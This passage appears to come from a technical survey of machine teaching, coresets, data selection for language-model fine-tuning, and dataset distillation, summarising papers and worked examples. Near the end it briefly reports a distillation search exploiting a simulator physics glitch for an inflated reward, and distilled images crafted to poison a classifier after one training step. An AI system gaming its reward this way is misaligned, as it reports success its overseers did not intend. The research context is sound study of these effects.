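The ridge example shows how this works when the message has to be training data. Suppose the regularizer pulls the parameters toward a pretrained model $w_0$ rather than toward zero, so the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$. The same algebra then gives $x = a(w^* - w_0)$ and $y = x \cdot w^* + \lambda/a$, so the input only has to describe the difference between $w^*$ and $w_0$. If they differ in 10 of a million parameters, the input has ten nonzero coordinates. Writing down the position and value of each takes about 36 bits, or 360 in total. Writing down the whole model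 would take 16 million bits, but the teacher would still use one example.

Such a difference can be very small in a language model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) adjusted only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in an eight-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, which then scored 91% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. One plausible reason is that the model also has to absorb details of the example answers' wording.

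The 26 bytes are the size of the change to the model, and the math problems used in training took up far more. But 26 bytes is too little to encode how to solve word problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the pretrained model.

### Counting training steps

Neither examples nor bits measure how long training takes. Most large models learn by gradient descent, in small steps that each depend on the current parameters. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, let the teacher watch the learner and choose a new example at every step. The learner changes its parameters from $w$ to $w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on that example and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Its squared distance from the target becomes

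$$\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert g\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,(w - w^*)\cdot g .$$

The teacher picks the example that makes this smallest. Liu and colleagues call $\lVert g\rVert^2$ the example's difficulty and $(w - w^*)\cdot g$ its usefulness. Early in training, gradients tend to be large and the difficulty term matters more, so the teacher favors easy examples. Near the target, gradients are small, and harder examples become worth showing. When they taught a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the teacher moved from easy digits to hard ones without any instruction to do so.

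Suppose a learner starts at $w = 0$ with squared loss, no regularizer and a learning rate of 0.01, and the target is again (3, 4). The example $x = (3, 4)$ with label 25 closes a quarter of the remaining distance each time the learner sees it, so coming within 0.1% of the target takes about 24 steps. The example $x = (6, 8)$ with label 50 closes the whole distance in one step. Each lesson contains one distinct, correctly labeled example, and the two take about the same number of bits to write down.

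Liu and colleagues prove that this holds more widely. If the teacher can construct any input up to a certain length, then for common losses the number of steps grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. If the inputs can be long enough, one step may be enough. A teacher who must choose from an existing pool needs more steps, because the pool may contain no example that points in the right direction.

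The proofs assume a teacher that can read the learner's parameters at every step. The researchers also built one teacher that sees only the learner's outputs and another that trains its own imitation of the learner. On the handwritten digits, the learner learned faster from all three teachers than from randomly chosen examples. In tests on synthetic data, the teacher's sequence also worked better than the same examples in random order, so some of the benefit came from the order. The largest models they taught were image classifiers, and they taught only the final layers of those.

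### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

The one-step lesson depends on the learning rate. If the rate is really 0.02, the example (6, 8) with label 50 sends the learner to (6, 8), which is as far from the target as its starting point was. At 0.03, the learner ends up twice as far away. A mistake about the starting point does less harm. If the learner starts at (0.4, −0.3), which is 0.5 from where the teacher believes it is, it finishes at (3.4, 3.7), which is 0.5 from the target.

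*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) finds the same contrast in a different learner, which gives every candidate classifier a score and multiplies that score by $1 - \eta$ whenever an example contradicts the classifier. The learner then picks a classifier at random, with probability proportional to its score. If the teacher's estimate of every starting score is within 50% of the true value, the learner's final error is at most three times what the teacher intended.

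No similar guarantee exists for the learning rate. For a misjudgment of any size, Devidze and colleagues can construct a case in which the learner ends up with an error of at least one half. The main danger is overestimating the rate and stopping too soon. Ten contradicting examples cut a wrong classifier's score to about a thousandth of its starting value at $\eta = 0.5$, but only to 35% of it at $\eta = 0.1$. Underestimating the rate wastes examples. The researchers saw both effects when they simulated a learner on 160 images of moths and butterflies. They suggest checking the learner's progress to decide when to stop, but someone who can only slip data into a training set usually can't do that.

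A lesson also stops being exact if the teacher guesses the regularizer wrong. In a one-parameter example from Zhu and colleagues, the target is 1 and the teacher, assuming $\lambda = 1$, shows $x = 1$ with label 2. But $\lambda$ is really 2, so the learner returns 2/3. The error is smaller when the input is longer, because the regularizer then has less influence. In the (3, 4) lesson, the same mistake leaves the learner 3.7% short of the target, but with $a = 10$, so that $x = (30, 40)$ and $y = 250.1$, the shortfall is only 0.04%. A teacher who doesn't know $\lambda$ can therefore get close by using long inputs, but can't hit the target exactly with any finite set. For the same reason, one dataset generally can't teach several different learners exactly the same thing.

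### Language models as learners

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. The teacher then chooses what goes into the prompt, and everything the model learned in training acts as its prior.

*Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (Ansari, Dutta and Das, 2026) calculates how many examples a prompt needs when the learner has almost no prior. The learner must identify a partial order, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs of items unranked. Each example is a pair of items, labeled with whether the first ranks at or below the second. If ten items are ranked in a single line, 9 examples are enough, one for each neighboring pair, because the other rankings follow from these. If there are no rankings among the ten items, the prompt needs 90 examples, because it must rule out a ranking in each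 direction for every pair.

The 90 examples become unnecessary if the prompt includes a statement that it lists every direct link between items. An empty list then means that there are no rankings, while the single line still takes 9 examples. Without such a statement, even a nearly complete prompt can be ambiguous. Ansari and colleagues checked all 219 partial orders of four labeled items and found that 11 of the 12 possible examples still left the last answer undetermined about 45% of the time. These are limits on what the examples logically imply, and the researchers tested no language models. A real model might answer correctly from its prior, particularly if the prompt uses a familiar relation such as "less than".

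*Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021) measured such a prior with GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI. The targets were short programs that turn one string of zeros and ones into another. For each program, the researchers computed the smallest teaching set, in bits, that would teach it to an ideal learner that always picks the shortest program consistent with the examples. They counted bits rather than examples because an example with input 010101 contains more information than one with input 0.

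These sets contained one to three examples. The program "print the first character" needs only one, the input 0 with the output 0. That example also fits "copy the whole input" and "always print 0", but "print the first character" is the shortest of the three programs in the researchers' programming language. A learner that measures simplicity differently may well choose one of the other two.

The largest GPT-3 model often did. On a sample of 300 programs, it got these shares of new test cases right:

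| Examples in the prompt | Simplest programs | Most complex programs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal teaching set | 37% | 10% |
| Two more | 47% | 19% |
| Five more | 75% | 22% |

An ideal learner would have scored 100% with the minimal sets. The extra examples made up for part of the mismatch between this learner's prior and GPT-3's, at least for simple programs. Some of the remaining errors probably came from GPT-3's limited ability, since it struggled most with complex programs. People did not share the ideal learner's prior either. On a smaller set of eight programs, 30 human volunteers scored lower on average than the best version of GPT-3.

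Telle and colleagues, whose GPT-5-nano experiment appeared in the first section, separate these two sources of error. Their learner may consider the right candidates but sometimes makes a mistake when it checks whether a candidate fits an example. One mistaken check can make a cautious learner eliminate the target for good, so more correct data makes this learner worse. If each check has a 10% chance of being wrong, the target has only a 35% chance of surviving ten examples.

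A more robust learner counts how many examples each candidate seems to fit and picks the one with the highest count. Telle and colleagues give a case with two candidates and two examples, either of which would be enough for a learner that made no mistakes. This learner misjudges whether a candidate fits the first example 10% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and a tie counts as a failure. Teaching succeeds 81% of the time with the first example alone, 64% with the second alone, and about 89% with both. Repeated or redundant examples, which are waste under the teaching dimension, can therefore help a learner that makes mistakes.

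Extra examples can hurt this learner even if its error rates are below one half and do not depend on the candidate. The paper claims they never can, but its own method of calculation contradicts this. If the learner misjudges the second example 40% of the time, the two examples together succeed with a probability of about 75%, compared with 81% for the first alone. The learner gives both checks equal weight, so an unreliable one can cancel a reliable one.

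With GPT-5-nano, Telle and colleagues also tried choosing examples by a simple rule that favors those the model would rarely misjudge as fitting the wrong candidates. For lessons with a single number, the rule picked numbers such as 10 for "multiples of 5" and 14 for "multiples of 7", and the model gave the wrong answer at most 2% of the time. They then used lessons with two numbers, where the model had to find a divisor of one that was not a divisor of the other. For "multiples of 11", the rule picked 55 and 190, and the model was wrong 39% of the time, the lowest error rate for any of the five targets. For "multiples of 17", it was wrong every time. The pairs were logically sufficient, but the model had to combine two facts, and its error rate on individual divisibility checks was a much poorer guide to whether it could do that.

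## Coresets: small subsets of real data

The teachers in the previous sections know which model they want. A developer with millions of examples and too little time to train on them all usually doesn't know this in advance, because the purpose of training is to find a good model. So the developer can safely replace the full data with a subset only if the subset works no matter which model turns out to be best.

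### The guarantee

A coreset is a subset $C$ of a dataset $X$, with a weight $u_x$ on each of its examples, such that

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_X(\theta)\ \le\ \sum_{x\in C} u_x\,\ell(x,\theta)\ \le\ (1+\varepsilon)\,L_X(\theta)$$

for every model $\theta$ in a class. Here $\ell(x,\theta)$ is the model's loss on one example and $L_X(\theta)$ is its total loss on the full data. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weighted loss on the subset is within 10% of the full loss for every model, good or bad. Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, call this a strong coreset. A weak coreset only has to be accurate for the best model.

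The best model on a strong coreset is nearly the best on the full data. Its full loss is at most $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times its coreset loss. Its coreset loss is no higher than that of the model with the lowest full loss, and that model's coreset loss is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times its full loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the full loss of the model chosen on the coreset is therefore at most $1.1/0.9$ times the minimum, or about 22% above it.

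A teaching set has no such guarantee. In the previous section, a single example, the input (3, 4) with label 26, taught a ridge regression learner the parameters (3, 4). The parameters (2, 5) fit that example better than the target parameters, but they could fit other data very badly. A learner trained on a coreset may return different parameters than it would from the full data, since the guarantee covers only the loss.

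### Sensitivity sampling

The obvious way to shrink a dataset is to draw examples at random and weight them equally. The estimated loss is then right on average, but a small sample can miss a rare example that accounts for most of the loss. Bachem and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line, all at 0 (say 1,000 of them) except for one at 1. The "model" is a single number, the center, and its loss is the sum of the squared distances from the points to it. If the center is 0, the total loss is 1, all of it from the outlier. A random sample of ten points misses the outlier 99% of the time, and the estimated loss is then 0. A random sample would need to contain half the dataset to have an even chance of including the outlier.

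Sensitivity sampling solves this in three steps:

1. Score each point by its sensitivity, the largest share of the total loss that it can have under any model. The outlier scores 1, because it accounts for the whole loss when the center is 0. Each zero scores 1/1,000, its share when the center is 1. The scores add up to 2.
2. Draw points with probability proportional to their scores. Each draw picks the outlier half the time and any particular zero once in 2,000 times.
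3. Weight each drawn point by one over its probability times the number of draws. With ten draws, the outlier counts 0.2 each time it comes up, and a zero counts 200.

If the ten draws split evenly between the outlier and the zeros, the outlier's total weight is 1 and the zeros' is 1,000, exactly as in the full data. If they split into four outliers and six zeros, the weights are 0.8 and 1,200, each off by 20%. About 400 draws keep the error within 10% in 95% of samples, and the same number would be enough for a million zeros. Merging the repeated draws leaves a coreset of two weighted points.

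Exact sensitivities are often as hard to compute as the best model, but upper bounds also work, though they require more draws. In k-means clustering, where the model is a set of $k$ centers, a quick, rough clustering gives bounds whose sum grows with $k$ but not with the number of points. The method keeps outliers whether they are rare facts or typing errors, so anyone using coresets to exclude poisoned data needs a different rule for selecting points.

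Random sampling is enough for some data. In *When is Uniform Sampling Optimal?*, Hu, Huang and Xu (2026) studied k-means on data drawn from round, bell-shaped clusters of similar size and spread, in a space with enough dimensions. They proved that a random sample of about $k/\varepsilon^2$ points is a strong coreset, even if the clusters overlap. For 100 clusters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 10,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 100,000 for the worst dataset. The sample has to be larger if one cluster is rare, because random draws seldom hit it. If the clusters are stretched instead of round, random sampling can need as many points as in the worst case, even when all clusters have the same size and shape.

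### Data that cannot shrink

*On Coresets for Logistic Regression* (Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues, 2018) proves that some datasets have no small coreset for logistic regression, a standard classifier, even with only two input dimensions. Logistic regression fits a boundary between positive and negative examples. An example far on the correct side has a loss near zero, while one on the wrong side has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

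The proof uses a game in which Alice has a string of $n$ bits. She marks $n$ positions along an arc of a circle and puts a positive example at each position whose bit is 1. She sends a coreset of these examples to Bob, who wants to know a single bit, say the 500th. Bob adds a negative example just inside the arc at position 500. If Alice has an example there, and others on both sides, no straight line can separate Bob's example from hers, and the loss is at least $\ln 2$. If she has none there, a line can separate his example from the rest, and the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. Bob can therefore read any bit from the coreset, so it must hold about $n$ bits. Each point takes about $\log n$ bits to write down, so the coreset needs on the order of $n/\log n$ points. For a million examples, that is roughly 50,000, up to a constant factor.

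The bound holds even if the coreset may include points that aren't in the original data. A teacher who knew which boundary Bob needed could teach it with two examples, but the coreset must be much larger because Alice doesn't know which question Bob will ask.

Munteanu and colleagues also found a condition on the data that makes small coresets possible. For a linear model with parameters $\beta$, let $m_i = y_i\,x_i\cdot\beta$, which is positive when example $i$ is on the correct side. The condition limits

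$$\mu = \sup_{\beta \neq 0}\ \frac{\sum_i \max(m_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(-m_i, 0)},$$

the largest possible ratio between how far a model gets examples right and how far it gets them wrong. If some line separates the classes perfectly, as in Alice's data, $\mu$ is infinite. If $\mu$ is small, every model gets a fair amount wrong, and only a few examples can have high sensitivities.

The first coresets for such data had size proportional to $\mu^3 d^3/\varepsilon^4$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, again ignoring logarithms. By 2024, Munteanu and others had reduced this to $\mu d/\varepsilon^2$. *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (Dexter, Drineas and Khanna, 2024) showed that the dependence on $\mu$ is unavoidable. At a fixed accuracy, any summary of the data, whether or not it consists of examples, needs about $\mu d$ bits in the worst case. The paper also showed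 how to compute $\mu$ efficiently, which the 2018 paper had conjectured to be hard.

On real data, $\mu$ can be modest. Munteanu and colleagues estimated it at 1.9 for a set of forest maps, 4.4 for web pages labeled as spam or normal, and 35 for records of network intrusions. Their method had lower errors than random sampling on all three. The gap was widest on the intrusion data. As the sample grew, their method's error soon fell below 4%, while the error of random sampling stayed above 15%.

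A regularizer can also make small coresets possible. Alishahi, Munteanu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification*, add a penalty of $\lVert\beta\rVert^2/k$ to the average logistic loss. If no input vector is very long, a random sample of about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples is enough for a coreset, regardless of the number of dimensions. A stronger regularizer means a smaller $k$ and so a smaller sample. In the previous section, by contrast, a stronger regularizer meant that an SVM needed more examples to learn a given target, because the teacher's examples had to overcome it. The regularizer helps a coreset because the developer can compute that part of the objective exactly without any data.

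Without the limit on input length, a random sample can give the wrong slope. In an example from Munteanu and colleagues, there are 50,000 negative examples at 1, 50,000 positive ones at −1, one negative at −50,000 and one positive at 50,000. The two extreme examples exactly balance the others, so the best slope is zero. A random sample of 1,000 misses both of them about 98% of the time, and fitting it then gives a steep negative slope.

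### Scores for deep networks

A deep network can often memorize its training data, so for almost any example, some setting of the parameters fits all the others and gets only that one wrong. Nearly every example therefore has a sensitivity close to 1, and sensitivity sampling doesn't reduce the number of examples needed. Researchers instead score examples by how the network behaves during training. They still call many of the resulting subsets coresets, including those compared with distilled datasets on ImageNet in the next section, but these lack a guarantee for every model.

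One family of scores measures difficulty, on the theory that a model learns little from easy examples. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) adapted five of them to language models. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. Two others use the probability that the model gives the correct answer, tracked over several passes through the data. One is the average of that probability, which is low for difficult examples, and the other is how much it varies. The fourth score measures how much an example's gradients vary during training, and the fifth measures how little the input helps the model predict the answer.

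Gradient matching is closer to the original idea of a coreset. It looks for a subset $S$ and weights $u_i$ such that

$$\sum_{i\in S} u_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\ \approx\ \sum_{i\in X} \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

at the current parameters $\theta$. A training step on the subset then changes the model almost as a step on all the data would. The match gets worse as the parameters change, so the developer has to keep choosing new subsets. According to Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, the leading selection methods for language models mostly choose once, before training, because repeated scoring costs too much.

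A third approach starts from a task that the developer cares about. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, often from a large pool that covers many tasks. The developer also has a few sample questions with answers from the target task, called queries, and wants the pool examples that would help most with them. If $g_z$ is the gradient on a pool example and $g_q$ the gradient on a query, one training step on the pool example with learning rate $\eta$ changes the query's loss by about

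$$-\eta\; g_q \cdot g_z .$$

The example helps if the two gradients point in similar directions. *LESS* (2024) made this practical. The developer trains the model briefly on a random part of the pool and saves several checkpoints. To save compute, this training changes only a small set of added parameters. At each checkpoint, the method computes the gradient for every query and the update that every pool example would cause, then compresses both into short vectors. An example's score is the cosine similarity between its update and a query's gradient, averaged over the checkpoints. The developer then trains on the examples with the highest scores for any query.

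With 5% of the pool, *LESS* beat random selection by 2 to 5 points on every model and test, and it often beat training on the whole pool. A true coreset is designed to imitate the full data, including whatever is irrelevant or wrong, rather than outperform it. LESS is closer to machine teaching because it selects data for a target, represented by a few queries.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gradient scores measure usefulness. They sorted a pool into ten bands by similarity to the queries, took 500 examples from each band and trained Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta, on each set. When they measured similarity with LESS's gradients, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. With two other measures, which need less compute and use a model's internal representation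 of the text, the loss showed no consistent pattern. But a lower loss didn't always mean better answers. In the nearest band, examples chosen with one of these two measures led to higher test scores than those chosen with LESS on four of five tasks.

### Choosing data with a smaller model

Another way to judge a subset is to train a small model on it and see what happens. Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, grouped training examples into clusters and searched for the best combination of clusters, mostly with reinforcement learning. The reward was the improvement in a 600-million-parameter model. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the chosen 5%. Their abstract says that this matched or beat the full data across four datasets, but their results show it for only two. The table gives accuracy in percent:

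| Dataset | All data | Random 5% | Best selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaHate (hate speech) | 83.2 | 72.6 | 94.0 |
| GooglePlay | 68.1 | 58.3 | 68.4 |
| ANLI (inference) | 64.8 | 54.2 | 57.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.4 | 40.9 | 45.7 |

The last column also favors selection, because it shows only the best of seven search methods for each dataset. The method that scored highest on MetaHate and GooglePlay did slightly worse than random choice on ANLI and less than a point better on MMLU. On MetaHate, the seven methods' scores ranged from 50.5% to 94.0%. Jha and colleagues think selection helped most on that dataset because it removed noisy examples. That fits another of their results, in which training on the 5% of examples with the highest loss scored 84.0%, also higher than training on the full data.

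Small models can also rank datasets wrongly. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 recipes for pretraining data. When a small GPT-2 model was trained on two versions of one dataset, a slight increase in the learning rate changed which version performed better. Large developers tune the learning rate for the data they choose, so a ranking at one fixed rate may not hold in the final run.

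Their remedy is to train the small model with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. The effect of a training step then depends almost entirely on how well the gradients align, which LESS also estimates, rather than on the curvature of the loss. With this change, the small model's ranking of the 23 recipes correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a tuned model eight times its size. The experiments covered only pretraining, with models of up to a billion parameters, so they don't show that the remedy works for choosing a fine-tuning subset.

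### Selection against random choice

Random selection takes almost no computing, so any other method has to beat it by enough to justify the extra computing. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that popular methods for selecting instruction data often failed to beat it consistently across datasets, budgets and tests. Selecting the data could even cost more than fine-tuning on all of it.

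In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison at a scale closer to commercial practice. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on subsets of a pool of 5.8 million examples and averaged the scores on seven tests. They selected a separate subset for each test in the first two columns below, and a single subset for all seven tests in the last column.

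| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Question helps least with answer (IFD) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Similarity by a text-embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Similarity by the model's own representations (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

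The two difficulty scores always did worse than random choice, and worse still when they had more data to choose from. A bigger pool probably contains more garbled or bizarre text, which these scores select because it is surprising. RDS+, which picks the examples whose representations inside the model most resemble those of the queries, improved with a bigger pool. Training on the 326,000 examples it picked, about 6% of the pool, worked as well as training on all 5.8 million. LESS beat random choice on the small pool, but computing gradients for the large one was beyond the researchers' budget.

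Selecting examples by difficulty also works poorly on cleaner data. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned two newer open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on subsets containing between 1% and 75% of each of three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection often matched or beat all five difficulty scores. To find out why, they grouped each dataset into clusters and measured how much each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always differed least, and accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was smaller.

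They then tried selecting for coverage alone by taking one example from each of many small clusters. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random choice, because a random sample already covered them. It beat every other method at small budgets on Tülu 3, a broad mixture of instruction data in which a small random sample can easily miss whole topics. This resembles the k-means result, where random sampling works well unless some clusters are rare.

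Selection therefore helps most when the pool is large and uneven, the developer can train on only a small part of it, and there are sample questions that represent the model's intended use. If the pool is a single, fairly uniform dataset, a random subset is usually as good. Nayak and colleagues compared subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples and found that targeted selection usually helped with smaller subsets, while random selection often caught up as the subsets grew. The best method also depended on the pool. When they switched from one collection of instruction data to another, similarity measures that need less compute than LESS matched or beat it on test scores. In some of their experiments, even the best subset left the model no better than it had been before fine-tuning.

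A larger selection can still be worthwhile if scoring takes little compute compared with training. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, RDS+ outperformed random selection at every subset size they tried. But scoring 5.8 million examples used so much compute that, for subsets smaller than about 326,000 examples, a developer with a fixed compute budget did better to train on more random data instead. The researchers also found that a smaller model could score the examples well, which would make selection worthwhile for smaller subsets.

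## Dataset distillation: small sets of synthetic data

A coreset can contain only existing examples. In dataset distillation, the researcher creates new examples, usually images, and adjusts every pixel until a network trained on them performs well on real data. The images don't have to look like anything recognizable, and some look like random noise.

### Optimizing the images

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, introduced the name and the first algorithm. It starts with a real dataset $X$, a network with weights $\theta_0$ and a few synthetic images $S$. One training step on the synthetic images changes the weights to

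$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(S, \theta_0),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The algorithm looks for the images and the learning rate that minimize $\ell(X, \theta_1)$, the updated network's loss on the real data. It works in rounds:

1. Train the network for one step on the current synthetic images.
2. Measure the updated network's loss on a batch of real images.
3. Work backward through the training step to find how each pixel affected that loss, and change the pixels and the learning rate slightly to reduce it.
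4. Put the network back to its starting weights and repeat.

The labels stay fixed, so an image that starts with the label "3" keeps it. This is the nested problem from the section on teaching learners that optimize, except that the researcher doesn't need to know the target model in advance. If training takes several steps, the algorithm must work backward through all of them, which researchers call unrolling. Each extra step takes more memory, and Wang and colleagues' main results use 30 steps or fewer.

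They tested small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10), each with ten classes:

| Training images | Starting weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 synthetic | known | 93.8% | – |
| 100 synthetic | known | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| 100 synthetic | random | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| 100 random real | random | 68.6% | 21.3% |
| All real images | – | about 99% | about 80% |

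Training on one synthetic image per digit gave 93.8% accuracy, but only because the algorithm optimized the images for the network's exact starting weights. When the images had to work for any random starting weights, even ten per digit gave lower accuracy.

A linear model with $D$ parameters and squared loss shows why. Each example moves the parameters along its own input, so one step on $M$ examples can move them in only $M$ directions. If the start is known, one example is enough, with an input that points from the start to the target. In the section on learners that optimize, the input (6, 8) did this for a learner that started at zero. If the start could be anywhere, the step has to correct errors in every direction, which takes at least $D$ examples, or 784 images for digits with 784 pixels. This bound is for an exact match from every possible start. The random starts in the experiments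 came from one distribution, and networks drawn from it respond to images in similar ways, so 100 images still helped.

Synthetic images made for a network with known starting weights are tailored to correct that particular network, and they often look like noise. Images made for random starting weights have to work on many networks, and some contain recognizable shapes, such as a ship.

Knowing the network's initial weights helps even more when the network is pretrained. Wang and colleagues adapted AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on a large photo collection, to new categories using one synthetic image per category. On a set of 200 bird species, it reached 38.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% after fine-tuning on all the real images and 7.1% with one random real image per species.

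An attacker can use the same algorithm. The researchers used it to create images intended to make a trained classifier confuse one category with another after a single training step. On CIFAR-10, these images worked much better than mislabeled real ones, even on networks the researchers had not used to create them.

### Three things to match

Most later methods avoid long unrolling by matching something that is easier to compute.

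*Gradient matching* compares single training steps. It computes the gradient of the loss on the real data and on the synthetic images, then changes the images until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. The coreset methods in the previous section also match gradients, but they only select and weight real examples. *Not All Samples Should Be Utilized Equally* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient matching favors difficult examples, which have the largest gradients. Its analysis of a simple linear classifier suggests that a very small set should concentrate on easy ones.

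*Trajectory matching* covers longer stretches of training. The researcher first trains networks on the real data and saves their weights along the way. The method then picks a saved point $\theta_t$, trains from there for $N$ steps on the synthetic images to reach $\tilde\theta_{t+N}$, and compares this with the weights $\theta_{t+M}$ that training on real data reached after a much larger number of steps $M$. It adjusts the images to minimize

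$$\frac{\lVert \tilde\theta_{t+N} - \theta_{t+M}\rVert}{\lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t+M}\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 would mean that a few steps on the synthetic images bring the network to the same point as the whole stretch of real training, and a value of 1 means that they bring it no closer to that point.

*Distribution matching* doesn't simulate a training run. It passes real and synthetic images through a network and adjusts the synthetic ones until their average internal representation matches that of the real images in each class. This takes little compute, but it ignores the loss. Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* that it can therefore leave the boundaries between classes in the wrong place.

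*Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared early versions of all three methods on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. With ten images per class and ordinary labels, a small network reached 20.1% accuracy with trajectory matching, 13.5% with distribution matching, 12.8% with gradient matching and 6.9% with random real images. But trajectory matching failed with a larger network, ResNet-18. The ratio above stayed at about 0.999 for good and bad image sets alike, so it gave the optimizer almost no information about how to improve the images.

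### Distilling a control policy

All of these methods start with a real dataset. *Behaviour Distillation* (Lupu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the reward from a simulated task to create synthetic examples. Each example pairs a state, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints, with an action to take in that state. A new network trained to imitate these pairs should learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward without any practice at the task.

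The method, HaDES, searches by trial and error. In each generation it makes 2,048 slightly altered versions of the current pairs, trains a network on each version and runs each network in the simulator. It then shifts the pairs toward the alterations that earned more reward. It uses only the final scores, so it doesn't have to work backward through training.

Two pairs were enough to train an optimal policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the network learns to go left when the pole leans left and right when it leans right. Four pairs gave competitive results on some simulated robot tasks. In their main comparison, Lupu and colleagues tested HaDES against direct evolution, which alters the network's weights rather than its training data. HaDES used 64 pairs for each of eight robot tasks and 16 for each of four simplified Atari games. With a known starting network, it matched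 or beat direct evolution on all eight robot tasks and three of the four games. With random starting networks, it did so on six of the robot tasks. Standard reinforcement learning still had an advantage over both.

Too few pairs limit what the network can learn. On a task with a humanoid robot, a network trained on four pairs learned not to fall over, but it scored only 1,013, and a robot that just stands still gets about 1,000. Performance also dropped with 256 pairs, possibly because the search works poorly when it has to optimize so many numbers.

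As with the distilled digits, pairs made for one known set of starting weights produced networks that earned more reward, but the pairs were less useful for networks with other starting weights. Pairs made for random starting weights also trained networks of other sizes, with learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 1,000. Lupu and colleagues also combined the pairs for two tasks and trained a single network on all 128. This worked as well as training separate networks when both tasks used a humanoid, but yielded only about half the usual score when the tasks used a running and a hopping robot.

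Although the final set is small, finding it takes an enormous search. For the robot tasks, the settings call for 2,000 generations of 2,048 networks, or about four million trained networks, to find 64 pairs. The pairs can then train a new network in seconds. The search also selects for anything that raises the score. In a standing-up task, it found a glitch in the simulated physics that let the robot launch itself into the air for an extremely high score.

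HaDES can also distill images. Networks trained on ten synthetic images, one per digit, averaged 90.1% accuracy on MNIST, below the 94.4% reached by the best earlier method. Both results are well above the 79.5% that Wang and colleagues got in 2018 using 100 images and randomly initialized networks.

### How much the labels contribute

Researchers who distill large datasets usually give the distilled images soft labels from a network trained on the full dataset. They often compute a separate soft label for every cropped or blended version of an image used in training, so one image can have hundreds.

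Dey and colleagues measured how much this matters on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-18 on each set of images with three kinds of labels. The table includes SRe2L, a widely copied distillation method for large datasets, and RDED, the best of the five existing methods they tested with ordinary labels.

| Images per class | Source of the images | Ordinary labels | One soft label per image | Many soft labels per image |
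|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | SRe2L | 2.8% | 14.1% | 30.9% |
| 10 | Random photographs | 5.1% | 20.0% | 28.8% |
| 10 | RDED | 14.3% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| 100 | SRe2L | 14.9% | 37.3% | 61.4% |
| 100 | Random photographs | 40.9% | 55.7% | 62.9% |
| 100 | RDED | 44.4% | 44.9% | 58.6% |

Much of SRe2L's apparent compression comes from its soft labels. With ordinary labels, its images score lower than random photographs. Many soft labels raise its score at ten images per class from 2.8% to 30.9%, but they help random photographs nearly as much. At 100 images per class, about 8% of the full dataset, random photographs with many soft labels score 62.9%, compared with 65.9% for the full dataset after the same amount of training.

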